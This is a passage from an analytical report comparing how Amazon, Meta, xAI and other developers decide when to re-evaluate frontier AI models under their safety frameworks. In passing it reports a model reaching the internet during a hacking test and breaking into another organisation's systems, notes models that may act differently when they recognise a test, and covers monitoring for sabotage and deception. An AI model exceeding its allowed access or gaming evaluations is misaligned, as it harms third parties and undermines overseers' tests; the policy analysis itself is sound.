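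Nemesys studied Nova 2.0 Lite far more thoroughly, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model was below the threshold overall, but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response, although the framework requires safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold.

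Premier might have given similar help with a radiological attack. It had scored about as well as Nova 2.0 Lite on most of the benchmarks above the hacking tests, and Nemesys had questioned it only about biology. Amazon's rule on updates didn't require the company to go back and check Premier, because a better test isn't an update to the model.

The Cybench percentages for cyber operations are based on only 40 challenges. Premier solved no more of them than Nova Pro did. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance, compared with Nova Pro's one, and six with guidance, compared with three. If Amazon had shipped this gain as an update to Nova Pro, someone would have had to decide whether it was "meaningful". The number of solved challenges had at least doubled, but the model still failed at 34 or more. Testers also tried Nova 2.0 Lite on realistic practice networks, working alone, with extra context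 and alongside a human. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security and no material help for a moderately skilled attacker.

The cyber tests of Premier didn't fully separate its abilities from its safeguards. In one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it could produce a working exploit, and Amazon's security teams cited the model's guardrails when they judged it safe. An attacker who bypassed the filters might have gotten further. A maximal capability evaluation is supposed to find the most a model can do, before its safeguards are evaluated.

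METR raised a similar concern about the third area. It reviewed Premier's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or performed much worse than the reference solution. It also reviewed logs from Amazon's simulations, in which several copies of the model worked together or competed under adversarial pressure. Automated judges flagged behaviour in 56 percent of Premier's scenarios, compared with 33 percent for Nova Pro, but METR saw no precursors of sabotage or deception. Because filters were active in these trials, METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off.

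METR thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to push Premier over the research threshold. It still advised re-testing the model periodically as its weights changed, which is more than Amazon's framework requires. METR also judged Nova 2.0 Lite to be below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. For that review, Amazon also gave METR information about how long it might use the model internally before release, although internal use does not trigger an evaluation under the framework.

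### Models without a report of their own

The two evaluations cover a small part of the Nova range. The first generation's language models also included Pro, Lite and Micro, but the Premier report includes Pro only for comparison and leaves out Lite and Micro. The abilities of all three can still change, as Amazon describes Premier as a "teacher" that customers can use to create customised versions of them. Because customers start that training, Amazon probably wouldn't treat the result as one of its own major updates.

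Nova 2 is a family of four models, but the January 2026 report covers Lite and gives no separate results for Pro, Omni or the speech model Sonic. Krishna and colleagues write that Amazon will publish reports on the other models as they become generally available. But Pro and Omni were already available as previews in December 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Some customers could therefore use a model before the public saw a report on its risks. Amazon may have tested these models privately. Its framework doesn't make clear whether a preview counts as deployment.

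In both evaluations, Krishna and colleagues write that the framework requires a risk assessment of "every release". The framework's own wording covers only new frontier models and major updates. If Amazon does test every release, it could remove much of the uncertainty by saying so in the framework.

### Nova Act and the inherited rating

Nova Act is an Amazon service that carries out tasks in a web browser using a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues discuss Nova Act in one sentence, where they call the Lite results "indicative" of the custom version too. They report no separate tests of the custom version and don't explain how it differs from the original.

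This amounts to an informal inherited rating. Amazon's framework has no rule for such ratings, whereas Meta has a written one. Amazon also doesn't say whether it considers the custom model a new frontier model, a major update or neither.

Some of the results probably carry over, since training a model to click through websites is unlikely to teach it much about nerve agents. It is less clear whether the results on cyber operations do. In one Cybench challenge, Nova 2.0 Lite examined a web application's code, found hidden addresses and extracted a secret value, completing all four parts of the task. Further training in browser work could make a model better at this kind of probing, or more persistent when a first attempt fails. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

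To justify the rating, Amazon would have to say what it changed, including the training data, the amount of training and the tools. It could then run the same inexpensive benchmarks on both versions to check that the custom one scores no higher, allowing for measurement error. It would need to repeat the cyber tests with the browser attached, because the two versions are most likely to differ there. Amazon would also have to confirm that Nova Act has the same safeguards, including the filters it added after the radiological finding. It would need to specify when the rating expires, since each later update to Nova Act could take it further from the model that Amazon tested. The European Code of Practice, which Amazon signed, sets similar conditions for relying on a "safe reference model".

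### Ergo, and the search for a newer framework

In July 2026 Amazon scaled back much of the Nova range to concentrate on a new frontier model. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) gave 14 September as Premier's retirement date and reported that development of Nova 2 Lite and Nova Act would continue. A Frontier Model Research team under Pieter Abbeel was responsible for the new model.

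Amazon announced Ergo, a model that can carry out coding and other long tasks autonomously, on 1 December 2026. Anyone can download the weights. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Amazon calls it the strongest open model from an American company but concedes that it doesn't match the best closed models.

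Whether Ergo needed a maximal capability evaluation before release depends on what "frontier model" means. The Seoul commitments use the term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Amazon could argue that Ergo doesn't qualify. But Amazon evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite, a smaller member of its family, under the framework, so it has evidently used a broader definition in practice. Under that definition, Ergo needed the evaluation.

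That evaluation matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. Several safeguards in Amazon's framework, such as input and output filters, work only while Amazon runs the model. Someone who downloads Ergo can leave them out, and Amazon's promise to re-evaluate before major updates doesn't obviously cover fine-tuning by other people.

Amazon had promised to revisit the framework by February 2026, and it may have done so without changing it. The search on 6 December found no separate Amazon framework for California's SB 53. Amazon needs one only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and Ergo may well be below that threshold. At six operations per active parameter per token, Ergo would reach 10^26 after about 300 trillion tokens, nine times as many as Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1. It would pass the European threshold of 10^25 after about 30 trillion. The European Code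 requires Amazon to have a framework with trigger points, so it may have given regulators a more precise rule than the one it has published.

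## Meta: from signals during development to a list of release events

Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, Meta has a written list of the releases and updates that call for a public risk report on a model. It added the list in April 2026, when it replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A web search in December 2026 found no later version. The list determines when Meta publishes a report, but Meta has separate, less exact rules on when it tests a model.

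### The 2025 framework

Meta (2025) described a process that took place almost entirely before release. It began with a "reference class", a group of existing models from Meta and its rivals that resembled the planned model in expected abilities, uses and compute. During development, Meta checked whether the new model was performing as it had expected from the reference class.

Meta also tracked "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need in order to help someone carry out a specific attack. It identified them through threat modelling, in which experts work out step by step how an attack could end in catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with little training makes a known biological or chemical weapon. The enabling capabilities included graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.

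Both measurements served as evaluation triggers. Meta ran its first tests on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. If the model was weak on the enabling capabilities, Meta continued training and monitoring it. If it was strong, Meta tested whether it could make the attack possible. For example, Meta would typically run cybersecurity tests on a model that became good enough at coding. Meta also "typically" repeated its evaluations towards the end of training. If it expected a model to significantly exceed the current frontier, it held a threat modelling exercise in advance to look for new kinds of risk.

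These signals were more directly related to the dangers than the general benchmarks in Microsoft's screening. But Meta set no numerical thresholds for them, arguing that existing evaluations couldn't support fixed ones. It left its experts to decide what counted as sufficient performance.

The 2025 framework listed no event, interval or amount of change that would require a new assessment after release. Meta said only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after revising the framework. This was a serious gap because Meta intended to keep publishing model weights, and outsiders can keep fine-tuning those models for years.

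### Which models count as "Frontier AI"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers three risk areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which is new. It applies to new or "substantially modified" general-purpose models that Meta is developing for deployment. A model counts as Frontier AI if it meets either of two criteria:

- **Relative capability:** The model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
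- **Compute:** Meta trained the model with at least 10^26 operations, including material modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The 2025 text was inconsistent about which models it covered. Its introduction included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary included only those that exceed them. A Meta model that equalled but did not surpass its rivals might therefore have fallen outside the framework. The new text apparently covers any model that is better than Meta's own earlier ones.

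The new definition also says that once Meta has found that one model would be dangerous without safeguards, every later model at least as advanced counts as Frontier AI, even if rivals are far ahead. The definition in the Seoul commitments has no such provision.

### When Meta publishes and when it tests

A preparedness report is Meta's published account of a model's risk assessment, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Meta promises one "in a timely manner" for each Frontier AI release to the general public, and lists four occasions, qualified by "as appropriate":

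1. Meta releases a new model that it pre-trained from scratch.
2. Meta releases a significant update that involved substantially more compute or crossed a risk threshold.
3. Meta releases an existing model with significant changes that materially increase its abilities in the risk areas, such as new tools, scaffolding or types of input.
4. Meta considers a report appropriate at any other time.

Meta also promises to update a report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment. Its examples are a major incident involving the model and a wider form of release, such as publishing the weights of a model previously available only in Meta's products.

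These rules affect testing indirectly, since a report has to include evaluation results. But whether some of the rules apply depends on what a test would find. Meta can't know whether an update has crossed a risk threshold, or made a model materially better at hacking, until it has measured the model's abilities. It could therefore act in good faith and still fail to publish a required report, because it never ran the test that would have shown the report was due.

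Meta kept the reference class and the enabling capabilities as triggers for testing during development, and it also assesses Frontier AI before deployment. The clearest addition concerns limited product trials, in which a small percentage of users get a model before everyone else. Meta "will" conduct a preliminary assessment before a trial if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the risk areas than models in earlier trials or releases. If the assessment reveals materially higher risk than Meta had previously found, Meta has to add sufficient safeguards before the trial starts.

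Meta does not require new evaluations of released models after a set period. It promises to assess the risks from its own staff's use of Frontier AI "regularly", but does not say how often. It sets a fixed period only for reviewing the framework itself, which it does at least once a year.

### How the compute baseline limits small updates

When deciding whether an update is significant, Meta compares compute with the cumulative total used for the last version that had a published preparedness report. This prevents Meta from avoiding a report by splitting a large update into several small ones.

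Suppose Meta publishes a report on a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, then releases four updates that each add 10^25. Compared with the version just before it, each update looks smaller than the last:

| Update | Cumulative compute | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the last reported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 10^25 | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 6 × 10^25 | 20% | 50% |
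| Third | 7 × 10^25 | 17% | 75% |
| Fourth | 8 × 10^25 | 14% | 100% |

If Meta regarded a 50 percent increase as substantial, the second update would meet the compute condition. None of the four updates would meet it if the baseline were the previous version.

The protection is incomplete because Meta doesn't define "substantial". The condition also applies only to a "significant update", so Meta could argue that an update is too minor to need a report even after the cumulative total has doubled.

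The rule also counts raw compute rather than effective compute, so it doesn't account for improvements in training methods. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its rebuilt methods can match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. With an improvement that large, a model trained with 10^25 operations could equal one that used to require 10^26. Meta would then know that a report was due only if it noticed the increase in ability.

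### A numerical trigger for harder hacking tests

Meta is most precise about cybersecurity, where it gives harder exercises to models that reach a set score on simple ones. The simple exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a security flaw to find hidden text. Meta measures the result as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

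If the model scores below 75 percent in every category of challenge, such as cryptography or web security, Meta rates its risk from network attacks and software exploits as "moderate or lower" and doesn't have to run harder tests. If the model scores 75 percent or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as "high" and must complete the harder tests before deploying the model as planned.

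Those tests resemble real attacks. The rating becomes "high" if, for example, the model takes over a corporate-scale network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

The first step is fairly sensitive because the model gets ten attempts. If a model had the same 13 percent chance of solving any challenge on one attempt, its pass@10 would be:

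1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

It would therefore go on to the harder tests despite failing 87 percent of the time. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so a model usually needs an average success rate above 13 percent to reach the trigger.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the procedure was applied to Muse Spark, the first model Meta released under the new framework. The model reached a pass@10 of 79.0 percent on the 40 Cybench challenges and 86.4 percent on another 198, and therefore needed the harder tests. The security firm Irregular found that it could solve 19 of 27 tasks that each required a single attack skill, but it completed none of ten full attack scenarios. It often managed the initial reconnaissance, then failed to move from one machine to the next. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate.

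This procedure determines how thoroughly Meta tests a model, but it doesn't specify when Meta has to repeat the simple challenges after releasing the model.

### Ratings that pass to modified models

Under section 3.3.1 of Meta's framework, "non-material" modifications that increase a model's abilities in the risk areas "are presumed to inherit" the original model's rating. These can include fine-tuning, scaffolding and new tools. The modified model needs safeguards at least equivalent to the original's, but it needs a new report only if one of the four occasions applies.

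Without a rule like this, every small fix would require a full set of tests. The rule is fairly safe when the original rating is "high", because the modified model keeps the strict safeguards. It is riskier when the rating is "moderate or lower", because the original model may have needed no specific safeguards.

Suppose a model scores 74 percent on its best category of simple hacking challenges, so Meta rates it moderate and skips the harder tests. Meta then adds scaffolding that would raise the score to 80 percent, but considers the change non-material. The presumption lets the model keep its moderate rating, although rerunning the challenges would have given it a provisional rating of "high". Meta doesn't require even this low-effort check before a model inherits a rating.

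The European Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, is stricter here because it requires light benchmarks to show first that the model has made no meaningful gain in ability. Meta's rule applies specifically to modifications that increase dangerous abilities, and it gives no baseline for judging whether an increase is material.

Meta doesn't explicitly say who decides whether a change is material. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the ratings, and the director is responsible for risk assessments and preparedness reports, so the decision probably falls to one of them. An internal governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and employees can confidentially report violations of the framework. But Meta doesn't promise to publish its decision when it decides a change isn't material, so outsiders may never learn of it.

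### How the new text answers earlier criticism

Since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised vague commitments across the industry, Meta has become more specific in several places. It named two executives as decision-makers, where the 2025 text referred to "a leadership team". It added the 75 percent trigger and committed to publishing its test results and reasoning.

Meta also changed its standard for judging a model's role in an attack. Under its 2025 text, a model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack wouldn't happen without that model. A dangerous model might have avoided that rating simply because a rival's model could give the same help. Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which it defines as being a material factor in the attack.

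The new text is still vague about changes to released models. The words "significant", "substantial" and "material" determine which updates need a report, but the text gives no numerical thresholds for them.

### Llama 4 and the Muse models

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after the original framework. That framework didn't require Meta to publish a risk rating or the evidence behind its decision. Meta planned to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, but it didn't specify what information about catastrophic risks they had to include.

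More than a year later, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) included some results for Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison. The model scored 26.1 percent on the virology test that Amazon also used, slightly above the expert average. The 2025 framework would not have required a new assessment of a released model even if the result had been much more worrying.

Meta published far more about Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026. That day, it introduced its new framework and the report on the model in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The report itself is dated 28 April and is more than 150 pages long. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high" in that area. It then added refusals and monitoring, and judged the remaining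 risk to be moderate or lower.

Meta had given early versions to a small share of users before the launch. It first ran preliminary assessments and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards, as the framework requires for a riskier model. It promised that its reports on future models would include any relevant incidents and test results from such trials.

Two more reports followed within three months:

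| Release in 2026 | What changed | What Meta tested | Cybench score on one attempt | Cyber risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | New model | All three risk areas | 65.4% | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June | Longer reasoning and several agents working together | A subset of the original tests | Not repeated | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Updated model with more tools and access for outside developers | All three risk areas | 92.9% | "High" not ruled out |

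Contemplating was mainly a change in scaffolding, so it fits the third occasion on Meta's list. Meta published a report but reran only the tests where it expected better reasoning to matter. It assumed that the model's ability to carry out hacking tasks was the same as Muse Spark's, partly because users could reach the model only through a chat window that lacked the necessary tools.

That is a good reason to expect little immediate danger. Meta's other reason, that the new scaffolding would give no meaningful advantage "for a given token budget" (the same amount of text processed), is weaker. Contemplating is designed to use much more computing power on each answer, and Meta had found that Muse Spark solved more hacking challenges when it could use more tokens. Meta would need to run new hacking tests before it could safely apply this assumption to a version with tools.

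Muse Spark 1.1 shows that a modest-looking update can change a model's risk assessment. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model's CyberGym score rose from 43.5 to 59.0 percent, and its Cybench score also improved. It succeeded in only 0.5 percent of attempts at the full attack scenarios, but Meta could no longer rule out a "high" cyber rating before safeguards. Meta retested the model and added safeguards for outside developers' access. If Meta had classified the update as non-material, the model could have kept Muse Spark's moderate rating.

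A month later, Muse Spark 1.1 provided a case where the rule on major incidents might apply. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described how the model had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another organisation's systems. Irregular, which was running the test, had failed to block internet access because of a configuration error. The breach closely matches Meta's example of when it would update a report. But the general rule requires an update only if the event materially alters the earlier risk assessment, so Meta could argue that the breach resulted from a fault in the test environment and revealed little new about the model.

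In September, Meta again had to decide whether an update was material. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the update's usability improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock. An agent that can work longer without supervision may also be better at a long cyberattack. Muse Wonder, released in October, was a clearer case. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the series as the company's most capable models and the next step in scaling up, so they almost certainly count as Frontier AI and need a preparedness report.

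## xAI: from no stated trigger to a yearly assessment and optional checks

Unlike Meta, xAI has set a fixed interval for reassessing its models. Its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 requires a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year (xAI, 2026). It also lists four kinds of event after which xAI "may" run smaller evaluations. xAI's earlier texts contained neither provision.

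A web search in December 2026 found no later version of the framework, which still has the name xAI on it, although the company has since changed its name. SpaceX absorbed xAI earlier in the year, and xAI began trading as SpaceXAI. In October, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the name would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October, use the new name but give the legal entity as SpaceXAI LLC.

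### What xAI wrote about timing

xAI published a draft in February 2025, a finished framework in August, a revision in December and the current text in June 2026. These are the phrases that bear on when it tests:

| Version | xAI's words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "intend to evaluate future developed models on the above benchmarks before public deployment" | Benchmark tests |
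| February 2025 | "prior to releasing it for general availability"; "prior to broad internal or external deployment" | Safeguards |
| February, August and December 2025 | "upon new major releases" | Sharing benchmark results, which is optional |
| August and December 2025 | "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" | Two numerical pass marks |
| August and December 2025 | "continue to re-assess the cyber misuse risks in future releases" | Hacking |
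| August 2025 to June 2026 | "continually evaluate and improve robustness to adversarial attacks" | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
| December 2025 | "Pre-deployment reviews include assessing benchmark results" | Release decisions |
| December 2025 | "before extensive rollout" | A review of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| June 2026 | "as appropriate, throughout the entire model lifecycle" | The whole risk process |
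| June 2026 | "at least once a year" | The full assessment |
| June 2026 | "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations at appropriate trigger points" | Lighter tests |
| June 2026 | "a precondition for release of our models for public use" | Risk evaluations |

In every version, xAI also promises to check regularly whether its benchmarks are still adequate, but this promise doesn't require xAI to run them on a model again.

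### The February 2025 drafts

In a first draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) said it intended to test future models before public deployment. A second draft, dated 20 February, kept the wording on timing (xAI, 2025). xAI therefore began with release as a trigger for testing, though it only stated this as an intention. METR's finding that xAI had no rule on timing fits the August text better than these drafts.

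The drafts applied only to models "not currently in development". In a data disclosure attached to its December framework, xAI says that Grok 4 began training around September 2024, before the drafts appeared. Of the models listed there, only Grok 4.1 began training after the drafts appeared. Its training began in about May 2025, and xAI had replaced the drafts by the time it released the model. xAI therefore released none of the listed models under its stated intention to test before deployment.

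xAI had not yet chosen its thresholds either. It wrote "X%" beside each benchmark, with an example. On the virology test that Amazon also used, the example was 15 percent, below the expert average and far below the 35.4 percent of the best AI models at the time. xAI apparently meant scores with the safeguards switched on, because it said that safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the thresholds. It promised an updated version within three months and took about six.

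### Two pass marks and no rule on repeats

In the framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) dropped the sentence about testing before public deployment. It set two pass marks for deployment instead, and xAI (2025) kept both in the revision of 30 December:

- The system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
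- The model gives dishonest answers to fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie, asks for its belief in a neutral setting, and compares the two.

The limit on restricted questions is less strict than it looks. Suppose a system had an independent 5 percent chance of answering each one. Someone who asked twenty would get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time:

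1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In practice, the questions that get through may be the milder ones. The blog ailabwatch raised a more basic objection to the MASK limit in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own.

Both pass marks are based on how a model behaves, whereas most of the example thresholds in February concerned what it could do. A new Grok could be far better at virology than the last one and still pass, as long as it refused to answer. xAI said in August that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. By December it had not added any, and it repeated the same sentence.

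Neither text has a rule for when xAI must retest a changed model, but the pass marks may imply one. xAI can't know that a system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions without testing it, and a score from an earlier version doesn't measure the current one. xAI also wrote of "maintaining" the rate, which suggests that the limit still applies after launch.

But xAI didn't say whether an update to a model already on sale counts as "system deployment", or whether it could rely on an older score. A system includes its filters and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A strict reading would require a new test each time a developer rewrote those instructions, which can take minutes, and xAI probably didn't intend that. xAI also allowed itself to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified,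 so a failed test might not have stopped a release.

The December revision came a little closer to a release trigger with its sentence on assessing benchmark results before deployment, though assessing results doesn't necessarily mean producing new ones. xAI also promised to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before extensive internal use.

xAI declared that the December text complied with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. But the text lacks the explanation that the law requires of when a changed model needs a new public report.

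### The rule in force since June 2026

xAI rewrote most of the framework in June 2026. It now names four main risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Besides the yearly assessment, it "may" run smaller evaluations at trigger points, which "may include" four situations:

1. xAI releases an updated model.
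2. A serious incident occurs.
3. The model's use, or its integration into xAI's systems, materially increases risk.
4. xAI has reason to believe that the basis for considering the model's risks acceptable has materially changed.

xAI says only that it "may" run the tests and that the listed situations "may" count as trigger points, so the list alone commits it to nothing. It doesn't define "updated" or "materially", or specify an earlier version to compare against. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce the risks but doesn't say who decides whether a trigger point is "appropriate". The third situation has the same problem as parts of Meta's list, because xAI may need to run the test to find out that the risk has increased.

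xAI is firmer elsewhere in the document. It writes that its evaluations come before wider deployment and are a precondition for releasing its models to the public. It also promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

Together, these statements require an evaluation before a new model reaches the public and a full assessment at least once a year. They are hard to reconcile for updated models. An updated Grok is a model that xAI releases for public use, so xAI would have to evaluate it first. But xAI also lists the release of an updated model as an occasion when testing is optional.

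One reading is that every release needs some evaluation and "may" covers only extra tests. This fits the wording slightly better because xAI makes no exception for updates when it calls evaluations a precondition, though xAI could argue that its results for the previous version satisfy the condition. The other reading is that the precondition applies only to new models, which would leave xAI free to decide whether to evaluate each update.

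The choice matters because, if updates don't require a test, xAI could release a version and replace it between two yearly assessments. Within a year of Grok 4's model card, xAI had published cards for at least five more versions: Grok 4 Fast, 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6. It is also unclear whether xAI must assess each model every year or may assess its current range together.

xAI has no fixed trigger for evaluations during training. It applies its risk process to "various checkpoints or versions of a model", but only "as appropriate". On its undated *Trust & Safety* page, the company describes safety evaluations from pre-training through deployment but does not specify when or how often it runs them.

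### Where duties in the European Code became options

xAI acknowledges in footnotes that it took terms and its analysis of the main risk areas from the European Code of Practice. Its fourth trigger point closely follows one of the Code's conditions for a full reassessment, but xAI gives itself only the option of a smaller test.

| Occasion | European Code | xAI's June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model first goes on sale | Full assessment | Evaluation required, depth not stated |
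| Trigger points that the company has chosen | Lighter evaluation required | Lighter evaluation optional |
| The case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident | Full assessment required | Lighter evaluation optional |
| Fixed interval | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | Full assessment at least once a year |

xAI could answer that the Code leaves the choice of trigger points to each company, and that its list only shows which ones it might choose. That would explain the wording "may include". It wouldn't explain why the evaluations themselves are optional.

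xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so it still has the stricter duties in Europe. The weak wording matters more under California's SB 53. The state could act if xAI skipped its yearly assessment, but it would have a much harder case if xAI ran no test after a serious incident.

### The missing pass marks

The June 2026 text no longer includes the two numerical pass marks, the names of the benchmarks, including MASK, or the list of steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's models must not help with. It still refers to "risk tiers" and to whether a model has reached "a threshold", but gives no figures for either.

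xAI now bases the decision on all the available evidence, including attacks by expert testers and the reliability of the tests themselves. That is a sensible way to judge a complicated risk, and the old limits were crude. But they let outsiders check xAI's work. Suppose an update raised a model's dishonesty rate on MASK from 43 to 55 percent. Under the December text, anyone could have seen that the new version failed. Now the outcome depends on tiers that xAI hasn't published.

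### Why xAI wants flexibility

In the August and December texts, xAI contrasts AI with fields such as aerospace engineering. It argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for developers to anticipate. Realistic tests are also hard to build, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. And a fixed limit can lead to the wrong decision. For example, a model with strong hacking skills might be worth releasing to trusted users if it helped defenders more than attackers. In June 2026 xAI added that it may change its approach as it learns more about what future models can do.

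These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests open, but weaker reasons to make repeat tests optional. If nobody can foresee how people will use a model, evidence that appears after release becomes more valuable. xAI could commit to running some evaluation after a serious incident without choosing the test in advance.

xAI's better argument is that it can watch Grok at work. The model answers users in public on X, the social network, where xAI says it observes problems and responds rapidly. This probably does catch offensive or false answers sooner than a yearly assessment would. It is much less likely to catch someone using Grok to plan a biological attack, who would hardly do so in public. xAI itself notes that most people use AI in private, which limits how much outsiders can report.

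### Grok 4: a launch in July and a model card in August

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, going by the account in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, the Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix the problem. None of the 2025 texts made such an episode a reason to test a model again. The current one would give xAI the option, if it regarded the episode as a serious incident.

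Eight days after xAI launched Grok 4, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model still had no system card, the safety report that other leading developers usually publish. xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch and the same day as the August framework. These are some of its results beside the example thresholds from February:

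| Test | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts | February example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments (VCT) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% | 15% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 47% | 44% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 87% | 88% | Not given | 65% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 43% | Not given | Not given | 30% |
| Dishonest answers (MASK) | 43% | Not given | Not given | 50% |

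Grok 4 exceeded the February examples on all four ability tests, but xAI had removed the safeguards to measure what the model could do, so the scores don't show that the protected product would have failed. With scores this high, the safeguards mattered a great deal, particularly in biology, which xAI called the area of highest concern. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons because of the model's strong abilities in biology and chemistry.

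The card gives no dates for the tests or the filters. xAI may have done all the work before 9 July and published it late, or it may have done some of it afterwards, in which case customers had access for a time to a model with expert-level virology skills and fewer protections. The card describes the versions "now available", so the results may reflect safeguards that xAI added after the launch.

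The MASK score was within the new limit, seven percentage points below the 50 percent at which the model would have failed. xAI attributed part of the model's honesty to its system prompt, so changing the prompt alone could affect whether it passed. xAI published no score for the other pass mark, which covers restricted biology and chemistry questions. It did report that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of a broader set of harmful requests, which is encouraging but isn't the same test.

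No version of xAI's framework clearly required a test before Grok 4 went on sale. The February drafts excluded models already in development, and the August framework came after the release. The Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed, did call for an assessment before deployment. Under the current framework, xAI would have to evaluate a model like Grok 4 before public release, but it promises only to document the results. It would also have to publish them if California's SB 53 covered the model.

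xAI's later practice has been better than its rules required. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, both describe reusing the refusal test from Grok 4. Running the same test on successive versions gives xAI a consistent baseline, which its framework has never required. The cards cover named releases, however, and don't show whether xAI also tests the smaller changes it makes between them.

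xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, still includes MASK, although the framework no longer has a pass mark for it. Five days later, xAI corrected the MASK result along with several others. Under the December text, a corrected rate of 50 percent or more would have meant that a model already released had failed xAI's own condition for deployment. Under the June text, the correction has no published consequence.

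## Other signatories: Naver, Magic, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA and those without a framework

In 2024, the South Korean internet company Naver aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. By comparison, xAI adopted a yearly interval in 2026. Naver published a new framework in July 2026 that includes neither the three-month interval nor the sixfold threshold.

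Five other signatories have published frameworks: Naver; Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses; and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

### Naver's sixfold rule

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, dated 17 June 2024, divided AI into three tiers. It required evaluations of "Frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, every three months "or when performance increases by 6x". It set no evaluation cycle for "Hyperscale AI" and left the cycle for "Future AI" open until such systems existed.

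Naver's sixfold threshold applies to performance, which is hard to measure in multiples. A model that already scores 20 percent on a benchmark, for example, can't improve its score sixfold. Naver suggested that the amount of training compute "can serve as an indicator" instead, because larger systems usually perform better. In practice, the rule would probably have meant a test after a sixfold rise in compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, published a month earlier, also combined a factor of six with a three-month interval, but applied the factor to effective compute.

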